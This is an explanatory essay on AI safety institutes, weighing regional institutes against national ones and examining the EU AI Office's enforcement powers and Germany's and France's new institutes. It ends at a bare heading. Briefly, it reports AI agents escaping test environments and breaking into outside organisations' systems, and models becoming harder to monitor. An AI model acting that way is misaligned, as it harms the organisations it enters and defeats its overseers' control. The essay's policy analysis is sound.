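# Regional AI safety institutes: whether and how they should complement national ones

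## What AI safety institutes do and what a regional one would be

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models and advises governments on the risks. Most AISIs have no power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than half a dozen other governments have since set up similar bodies or promised to. Almost all are national, meaning that one government pays for the institute, sets its priorities and receives its results. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) uses a definition that calls them "domestic institutions".

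A regional AI safety institute would do some or all of this work for several neighbouring states. The idea has circulated since mid-2024, mainly for countries too small or too poor to build a serious testing laboratory alone. The European Union already has something close to one in the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Whether other groups of neighbours would gain from a shared institute depends on which parts of the work improve when states pool them.

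### What the first institutes have in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three are part of government, rely on technical specialists and concentrate on the safety of advanced AI. In practice, they work on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that people cannot control. None is in charge of AI policy in general, and none can fine a company or block a release.

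Araujo and colleagues see advantages in placing an institute inside government without giving it regulatory power. Being in government helps it gain access to companies' systems, because a company that refuses voluntary testing risks compulsory rules later. It may also let the institute see sensitive files that a university could not. Lacking regulatory power keeps the institute small and quick, since it doesn't need the heavy procedures of an agency that awards money or imposes penalties. They concede that an agency that both tests and regulates might write technically better rules.

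The institutes' work falls into research, standards and cooperation, all of which involve evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Researchers at the institutes devise these tests and study how to judge safety from the results. The UK institute, for instance, has worked on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards work turns one laboratory's method into a procedure that others can follow. The American institute drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models, while Britain left formal standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute. Cooperation covers agreements with companies and other institutes, and larger projects such as the international scientific report on advanced AI, which the UK institute organised.

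Not every AI safety institute runs its own laboratory. By October 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, only the British institute had published substantial evaluation work. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development and planned to use tests from partners abroad. An institute can therefore be a laboratory or a body that knows enough to use other laboratories' work. A group of poor countries could afford the Japanese design long before it could afford the British one.

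### How an institute tests a model

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Such pre-deployment access was new at the time. According to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), companies only briefed officials on the risks of their most capable systems, known as frontier models, until the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. At the summit, several companies committed to independent testing.

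How much testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, distinguish black-box access, in which testers send the model prompts and read its answers, from white-box access, in which they can also examine its inner workings. They also distinguish access to a model before its final tuning from access afterwards. Tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so testers who see only the tuned version can measure how often it refuses, but will find it harder to tell what it could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

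The testers then have to turn each concern into tasks they can score. In tests published in May 2024, the UK institute examined whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm, whether they could carry out long sequences of actions on their own, and whether users could bypass their safeguards. A simple way to test safeguards is to write harmful requests, apply known tricks for bypassing them, and count how often the model complies. Testers repeat these runs because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The UK institute has released its testing software, Inspect, as open source so that other laboratories can use it.

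An institute sends its test results to the developer, who may still have time to fix a weakness, and to its own government. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also went to the American institute. The results do not certify that a model is safe. Kore and Dhawan explain in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the UK institute does not declare any system safe, and that it keeps some details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the test.

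An institute without legal powers also cannot stop a release because of a bad test result. This issue is still open in Germany, which decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists what happens after researchers find a serious risk as one of the consequential choices still to be made.

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argue that developers can train a model on the test questions, and that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour enough to make an earlier evaluation irrelevant. They add that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a given sector or on a given group of people. Regional institutes could help with this last problem, because these effects differ from place to place and researchers in London have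 no special knowledge of most of them.

### Spread and renaming

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Japan opened its institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre, and Canada and France announced bodies with similar tasks.

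Countries that started later have moved more slowly. India's technology ministry announced an institute in January 2025 to link the ministry with companies and research institutions across the country, but advertised for a director only in May 2026. The institute was still not operating that autumn, according to an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. On 8 June 2026, Germany formally decided to establish an institute, but its scope was unsettled, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

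Meanwhile the two oldest institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, set out a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, added a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and excluded work on bias and freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Critics cited by Kore and Dhawan disagreed, pointing to harms the institute would no longer examine. Whether the work changed seems to depend on which harms one means. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech, but a ministerial statement ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), still promised tests of open and closed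 models and still recognised that the models themselves could be dangerous, even without a malicious user.

The US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre kept voluntary testing agreements with developers and continued the work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The department also told the centre to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and to resist foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome.

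National institutes follow their governments' priorities, which can shift within a year or two. *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (MLex, 2026) reported that in July 2026 ministers also moved responsibility for the British institute to the Cabinet Office. Because British and American test results reflect those governments' priorities, countries that borrow them can expect to learn a good deal about weapons and hacking but little about discrimination. A body that answered to several governments would be harder for any one of them to redirect, though they might take a long time to agree on its initial direction.

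### Four institutional forms

People use "regional AI safety institute" loosely, for arrangements that can work quite differently. Suppose a developer is about to release a new frontier model across a region of ten countries.

With a regional laboratory, the ten governments pay for one team of testers and shared computing power. The laboratory asks the developer for access, runs its tests and sends the findings to every member. Each member then decides for itself what to do. This is the simplest meaning of "regional AI safety institute", but such a laboratory has so far only been proposed.

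A regional regulator with a testing unit can enforce rules as well as test models. The EU's AI Office has an AI safety unit that does similar work to a national AISI, but the Office can also demand information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act. A bad test result there may start a legal process, whereas at a national institute such as Britain's it leads to a discussion with the developer.

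A regional network has no laboratory of its own. Officials from the ten countries agree on methods, exchange findings and perhaps train one another's staff. The new model gets tested only if a member has the means to do it or a partner elsewhere does. The ASEAN AI Safety Network in Southeast Asia is an example.

The international network of AISIs, which governments agreed to form at the Seoul summit in May 2024, links national institutes and the AI Office across continents but is not a layer above them. NIST described the network's priorities as joint work on research, testing methods, the interpretation of results and the inclusion of more countries. The network does not represent regions, and when a country joins, its neighbours do not gain a seat.

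The distinctions matter because advocates tend to cite Europe as the precedent. Much of the AI Office's power comes from a statute that binds developers in a very large market. A laboratory or network in another region could copy the Office's staffing and tests, but it would still have to rely on developers to grant access to unreleased models voluntarily.

### Where the regional proposal came from

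The idea appeared in print in July 2024 in *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that reports on a small expert workshop. The workshop was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it. The memo's summary lists "the potential formation of regional AISIs" among the workshop's takeaways, questions and trade-offs, but takes no position for or against it.

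Araujo and colleagues took up the idea in October 2024 as a way to reduce duplicated work. They worried that each new national institute would run much the same general evaluations as the last, with diminishing returns. They suggested that institutes could specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which are part of the chip supply chain, might concentrate on the governance of computing power, and Canada and Britain on research. They also suggested regional institutes, especially where countries are small, but gave that idea only one sentence. They warned that any division of labour would create its own problems. It is unclear, for example, how an institute that only does research and one that sits inside a regulator should share findings.

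*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a January 2025 report by Podar, Baffour and colleagues for the youth advocacy group Encode, called on richer countries to support AI safety institutes in the Global South. Written ahead of the Paris summit, it is often mentioned alongside proposals for regional institutes, but it did not propose that several states share one. It called for a feasibility study within six months to identify bottlenecks and local needs, funding proposals within a year, and groundwork within two years, by January 2027. It also asked established institutes to adapt their safety protocols to local conditions, host fellows and plan joint responses to AI emergencies. The feasibility study would be a natural place to compare a shared institute with separate ones, though the report did not include that comparison in its plan.

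In November 2025, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi launched a report on AISIs for the Global South (LIRNEasia, 2025). The Centre advises these institutes to fit their work to "local and regional realities" and names scarce resources and weak representation in international safety processes as the main obstacles.

### The case for a regional body and the case against

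Supporters can claim four benefits: lower cost, better access to models, local knowledge and a stronger voice abroad. Hiring is expensive because AISIs compete with very rich companies for engineers, and Variengien and Martinet note that many countries lack the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems at all. Ten governments that could each hire two specialists might together hire a team. On access, supporters hope that a developer who would ignore a small country will respond to a bloc, and will prefer one set of security arrangements to ten.

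Local knowledge is the benefit with the most concrete examples. Podar and colleagues imagine a medical model that performs well in Europe but fails in Africa, where diseases and the way care is delivered differ. In October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and the company AICE Africa opened a centre with plans for a laboratory that would test AI against African conditions, according to *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* in Kenya's The Standard. A regional institute may also give neighbouring countries a voice that none of them would have alone. All the institutes that Araujo and colleagues surveyed belonged to high-income countries or the EU.

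The first objection to a regional laboratory is that it may duplicate the work of national institutes and the international network. Araujo and colleagues answer that some redundancy is healthy because it adds a line of defence. This holds for checking results, but less well for requests for access, where a developer faces the same questions twice in the weeks before a launch. Slowness could do more damage than duplication. The first institutes were fast partly because they had short chains of command, and Araujo and colleagues judge that traditional multilateral organisations are often too slow for this field.

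The need for secrecy makes better access harder to achieve. Test results can expose trade secrets or show how to build a weapon, so companies may not want many governments to see them. Variengien and Martinet add that institutes work under different legal mandates, which can prevent them from sharing results even when they want to. The more freely a regional body shares findings with its members, the less a developer is likely to show it, but restricting those findings gives members less for their money.

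A country that joins a regional institute also gives up some capacity of its own. The Hindustan Times article argues that India's armed forces need tests they can trust, and that nobody should rely on a firm to vet the military systems it sells. A defence ministry could similarly distrust a laboratory it shares with neighbouring countries. If a small state's few specialists leave for the regional body, nobody at home may be able to understand its reports. Members may also have unequal influence. An opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance*, favours regional cooperation on AI but warns that one country may come to dominate the rules and squeeze out the rest.

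## The European AI Office: a regional body with legal powers over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act entered into force that August. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists the Office's functions as enforcing the Act, preparing guidance and standards, leading work on a code of practice for developers, and researching AI safety. The Office also represents the Commission in the international network of AI safety institutes.

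The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, rather than an independent agency. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to supervise general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the Office. The Office's staff can investigate a company, but the Commission decides whether to fine it. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy and has other matters to negotiate with the US government.

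According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office has six units, several of which promote the use of AI in industry, health care and public services. The Future of Life Institute's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024) describes the AI Safety unit's task as evaluating general-purpose models with systemic risk and working with companies to identify those risks and ways to reduce them. The unit has just over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

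### The powers, applied to one model

The AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm across the Union market from the most capable of these models. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore use 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

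Developers usually know these figures before a training run starts. Article 52 therefore gives the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market, two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. This power will matter more as developers learn to train better models with less computation.

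Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so that the Commission has someone there to contact. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Commission's list of risks, as given in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), covers disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear material, cyberattacks, models that people cannot control, the manipulation of people and harm to fundamental rights. Most of these risks, though not harm to fundamental rights, would be familiar to the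 British institute.

Independent experts and businesses can report problems to the Office. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send it a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, and no more than three are nationals of any one country, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and a written justification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It can lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, demand information or begin an evaluation. Businesses that build products on another company's model can file a formal complaint under Article 89(2), through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

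Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can also request the documentation that the provider already has to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must give its reasons, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to first consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, so small countries get a hearing but no country gets a veto. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights (the parameter values learned in training), its source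 code, the machines that host it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off any logging that would show the company what the testers are doing. National institutes have to negotiate for this kind of white-box access, and a developer can decline.

After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that the evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can act sooner. The implementing regulation allows it to keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial review suggests an infringement.

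Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model or disregarding a required measure. It must first send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the company can challenge the final decision at the EU's Court of Justice. These safeguards protect companies, but they mean that a fine will arrive long after the release that caused it, so the interim measure is probably more useful in a fast-moving case.

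### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act states the duties in general terms. Article 55, for example, requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

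Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers have the same obligations whether or not they sign. Signatories may use the Code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards exist, while other providers must do so by other adequate means. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. According to EUbusiness, it promised close help during the first year, particularly to signatories.

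Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. OpenAI and Anthropic later received the most pointed questions the Office has sent, even though both had signed.

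The expectation that outside experts will test very capable models comes from the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described such testing as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, but does not say that outsiders must do it. A provider that hasn't signed the Code therefore has more room to argue that its internal tests are adequate.

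### The record since August 2026

Large developers were slow to cooperate while the Office could not compel them. In March 2026 an official there said that they hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data, although some smaller providers had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office.

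About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 20 companies received another set of requests, on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports more than 30 for that second set, which may be the total for both. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms received requests, and said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

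The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little misleading. The Act lets companies leave a "simple" request unanswered, but that type of request concerns finished AI systems. Article 91 requires model providers to answer.

Two incidents that summer gave the questions some urgency. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to a Euronews report, both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and turned to formal requests. Constantin (2026) summarises the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but did not verify it independently.

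The Commission was investigating both companies in the everyday sense, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described, but in November Virkkunen was still speaking of formal investigations as a possibility. She told Portuguese journalists that the companies had answered the August requests and that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and which models were responsible. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

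Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Compulsory reporting is limited because companies can report only what they have noticed. To learn more, a regulator needs its own tests or staff who can inspect company records.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the Act does not cover testing. Their argument is strongest for models that no customer can yet use and weaker for models that were already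 on sale when the company tested them, because the same recital preserves the provider's obligations once a model is on the market. The Commission seems to be taking a broader view of the Act, since it is asking whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. If the lawyers are right, the Office will have the least power before release, when national institutes prefer to test.

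By early December 2026 the Commission appeared to have ordered no compulsory evaluation or corrective measure and fined no model provider. Campaigners wanted it to move faster. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares before the powers took effect that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of a fine is not yet strong evidence of how the Office will enforce the rules. A better indication will be whether it uses its right to test a model when a company's answers leave doubts.

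### Supervision that moved from national authorities to the Office

The AI Act leaves most finished AI products to national market surveillance authorities, but it has always let the Office supervise products whose maker also developed the underlying model. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, agreed in May 2026 and in force since late July, made this power exclusive to the Office and extended it.

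Under the amended Article 75(1), the Office oversees AI systems from the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq explains. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If a Dutch firm builds a hospital tool on OpenAI's model, the Dutch authorities remain responsible for it. A new Article 75a lets the Office inspect the premises of companies whose systems it supervises and interview people there. The European Commission justified the transfer of oversight as a way to reduce fragmentation, since the developer of a popular chatbot might otherwise have to deal with authorities in 27 countries.

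The change will take time to have much effect because many of the duties that the Office could enforce do not apply yet. The same package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products. But a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, and the Office and national authorities share its enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

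Other regions can learn from the direction of this change. EU governments first kept most product supervision at home, but within about two years of passing the Act they gave up the part where every national authority would have supervised the same few companies. They still supervise the products of local firms, where a national authority is closer to the company and its users.

### Who runs the tests, and what the public sees

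The Office has three sources of testers. Its AI Safety unit evaluates models and develops methods, and it recently gained a lead scientific adviser to support that work, according to Mätzler. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, helps evaluate models. The Commission can also appoint outside experts from the scientific panel, from a list of approved specialists or through ordinary public procurement.

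The European Commission's implementing regulation sets conditions for these outside experts. Before appointing one, the Commission must look at any shared ownership, staff or funding with AI companies and at contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. The rules make sense, but they reduce the number of suitable candidates, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that build them.

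It is hard to tell how much testing the Office could do alone at the end of 2026. In September the Commission said it was still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission would not discuss particular models. The signatories of the November open letter pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

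The public has seen very little of the results. The Commission announces the subjects of its requests and the meetings of its advisers. Its page *AI Scientific Panel* lists a special session of the scientific panel on 9 October 2026 about loss of control. The Commission hasn't published the companies' answers, and it seems to have released no test results for any named model. The British institute published its first results in May 2024, about six months after its launch, without naming the models, and published results for a named model that November. An EU official who did the same might disclose a trade secret or weaken a case that the Commission later had to defend in court, so the Office is likely to remain more secretive than the British institute even once it tests regularly.

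### Safety institute or regulator

There is a good case for counting the Office as an AISI, even though it isn't called one. Its technical team evaluates frontier models for much the same dangers as the British and American institutes do, and it develops testing methods that others could use. Other governments treat it as a counterpart by including it in the international network. Its powers could even be seen as an improvement on the usual design, because they let it require the access that other institutes have to ask for.

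On the opposing view, those powers change the nature of the work, because what the Office finds in an evaluation may become evidence against the provider. Companies therefore have reason to be less candid, and the reluctance of large providers in March 2026 suggests that some were already cautious before the Office could punish them. Most of the Office's duties also lie outside safety testing. It checks copyright policies, which national institutes don't do, and it has to promote AI in hospitals and factories while supervising the companies that supply it, which none of the first national institutes had to do.

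The second view better describes the Office as a whole, although the AI Safety unit alone is close to a regional AISI. The unit shows that staff from many countries can form one technical team and serve 27 governments. It doesn't show that developers would open their models to a team with no regulator behind it, because the unit has never worked without one. Even in 2024 and 2025, companies knew that the Office's legal powers were coming.

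### Why other regions cannot copy the powers

The Office can demand a model's weights because EU countries have agreed by treaty that some EU laws apply directly in each of them, without national parliaments having to pass them again. The AI Act is one such law, and so is the implementing regulation on evaluations, which is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The Commission itself applies the rules to companies, the Court of Justice settles disputes, and member states help collect the fines.

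Ten neighbouring countries without such a treaty could copy the text of Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act into an agreement. Each would then have to ratify it and pass its own law giving the shared body authority over companies on its territory. If one country later declined to enforce an order against a developer because it hoped to attract that developer's data centre, the others might have no court that could make it comply. Supranational law also exists outside Europe. Decisions of the Andean Community in South America, for example, apply directly in its member states, but the Community has nothing comparable to the AI Act so far. Most regional organisations can only recommend rules to their members.

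A similar law would still have less force elsewhere. The EU is a large, rich market, so most developers benefit from answering the Commission's questions. In a small market, a developer might prefer to withdraw its product rather than hand over its weights to a laboratory it doesn't trust. Foreign governments can also put pressure on regulators. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different digital law in July 2026, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. A group of poorer countries would have much less leverage against such a threat.

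Other parts of the European arrangement need money and agreement but no power over companies. Neighbouring states could appoint a common panel of experts, limit how many come from any one country, and let their national authorities call on it for help, as the EU panel's rules allow (EUR-Lex). They could also send developers one shared set of questions instead of each sending its own. Developers could ignore the questions, so the states would have to give them a reason to answer other than legal obligation.

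## Why Germany and France set up national institutes alongside the AI Office

The EU's two largest economies have both opted for national AI safety institutes, France setting one up in January 2025 and Germany deciding on one in June 2026, although the AI Office already has the job of evaluating the most capable models for all 27 member states. Neither institute can give orders to developers. The argument for the German institute is that somebody should work out what new models mean for Germany in particular, which the AI Office doesn't do.

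### How Germany came to have one

Germany promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to support the creation of AI safety institutes, but it took more than two years to act. Lobbying for a German institute began well before the decision. *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register by the Berlin think tank Kira, proposed an independent scientific body that would study AI threats to national security and have no regulatory role.

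Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, seems to have made the idea of a national institute urgent. Mythos found security flaws in various programs, including flaws that people had overlooked for decades. Wählisch recounts that Germans began to debate whether attackers could use the model against the country's financial system. *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, from dpa-AFX, reports that the German government had no access to it at first.

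On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, a body of ministers and security officials under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to set up the institute. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said its experts should quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government on them. He named the British institute as an example to follow.

The German government began with a "virtual" institute instead of waiting to build a new organisation. It uses the staff and facilities of two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Pralle and colleagues report that the virtual institute was working by early August. On 31 August the digital and interior ministries announced that the institute had opened in Berlin under the name AISI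 Deutschland. Lawyers and lobbyists mostly call it DE-AISI.

The two agencies divide the work by type of danger. The BSI covers security, which means protecting AI systems and their data against attack and misuse. The BNetzA covers safety, which concerns unintended faults. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives the examples of a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour on an X-ray.

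This division works for cars and X-rays but less well for frontier models. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The BNetzA would handle these incidents as malfunctions, but they were also cyberattacks, which the BSI handles. The two agencies will have to handle many of the most serious cases together.

### What the institute may do and what remains open

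The institute's tasks are to evaluate capable models, analyse their effects on security, advise the federal government and build up German expertise, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). It should also work with foreign partners on common standards, but it is not a regulator. In the first phase, the two agencies are looking mainly at models' cyber capabilities and, increasingly, at the danger of people losing control of the models, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

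OpenAI declared in the lobby register on 5 August that it was campaigning for a German AI safety institute and offering its experience from other countries (OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)). This is some evidence that large developers are comfortable with a body that tests models but cannot punish developers.

The scope of the institute's work is unsettled. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind, but by 31 August the ministries had promised a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. They also wanted the institute to assess AI's opportunities for Germany and to share security findings with businesses and civil society.

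*Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that Germany's institute should have a narrow mandate, studying cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and leaving employment, consumer protection, data protection and ethics to other authorities. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to also cover privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in hiring, health care and policing.

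Bitkom's narrow mandate would keep the institute from overlapping with other German authorities, but it would overlap heavily with the AI Office, since all four of Bitkom's subjects are also on the Commission's list of systemic risks. The wider mandate would instead overlap with the work of national authorities, which already supervise most of the AI products used in workplaces and hospitals.

The institute's legal form is also undecided. Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, like Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, and Bitkom wants the same. The main attraction is that a company could have more freedom over pay and budgets than an ordinary federal office, although parliament would have to grant much of that freedom by law. The government would still appoint the director and could issue instructions.

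Germany has long spread its federal institutions across the country, so the institute's location has attracted more lobbying than its importance deserves. The state of Saarland offered to pay the institute's rent for a time, and Bavaria campaigned for Munich. Berlin won the first phase because it is close to the ministries, but the second phase could still go elsewhere.

Little has been settled since August. In October the government told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) records that on 13 November parliament debated a Green motion to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body, then sent it to committee. The motion is unlikely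 to pass as it stands because the Greens are in opposition, but it suggests that the institute was not yet such a body.

### France's institute without a legal body of its own

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is an arrangement between four existing organisations and has no separate legal existence. The four are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, a laboratory that tests and certifies products; and PEReN, a government team of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms. Two government departments steer their joint work: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for business.

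Inria and LNE had already started an AI Evaluation Center together in 2024 to develop tests, provide the computing facilities to run them and hold regular evaluation campaigns, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. INESIA added the cybersecurity agency and the platform specialists, and put a defence office in charge. Like Germany, France therefore treats the subject largely as a matter of national security.

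Linking existing bodies is quick because the staff, buildings and security clearances are already there. But each organisation keeps its own budget and priorities, so the institute's work is limited by the staff and money its members choose to give it. In Germany, one of those members, the BNetzA, is also the country's main enforcer of the AI Act, so developers may fear that it will use what they voluntarily share with the institute for enforcement.

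### The national-security argument

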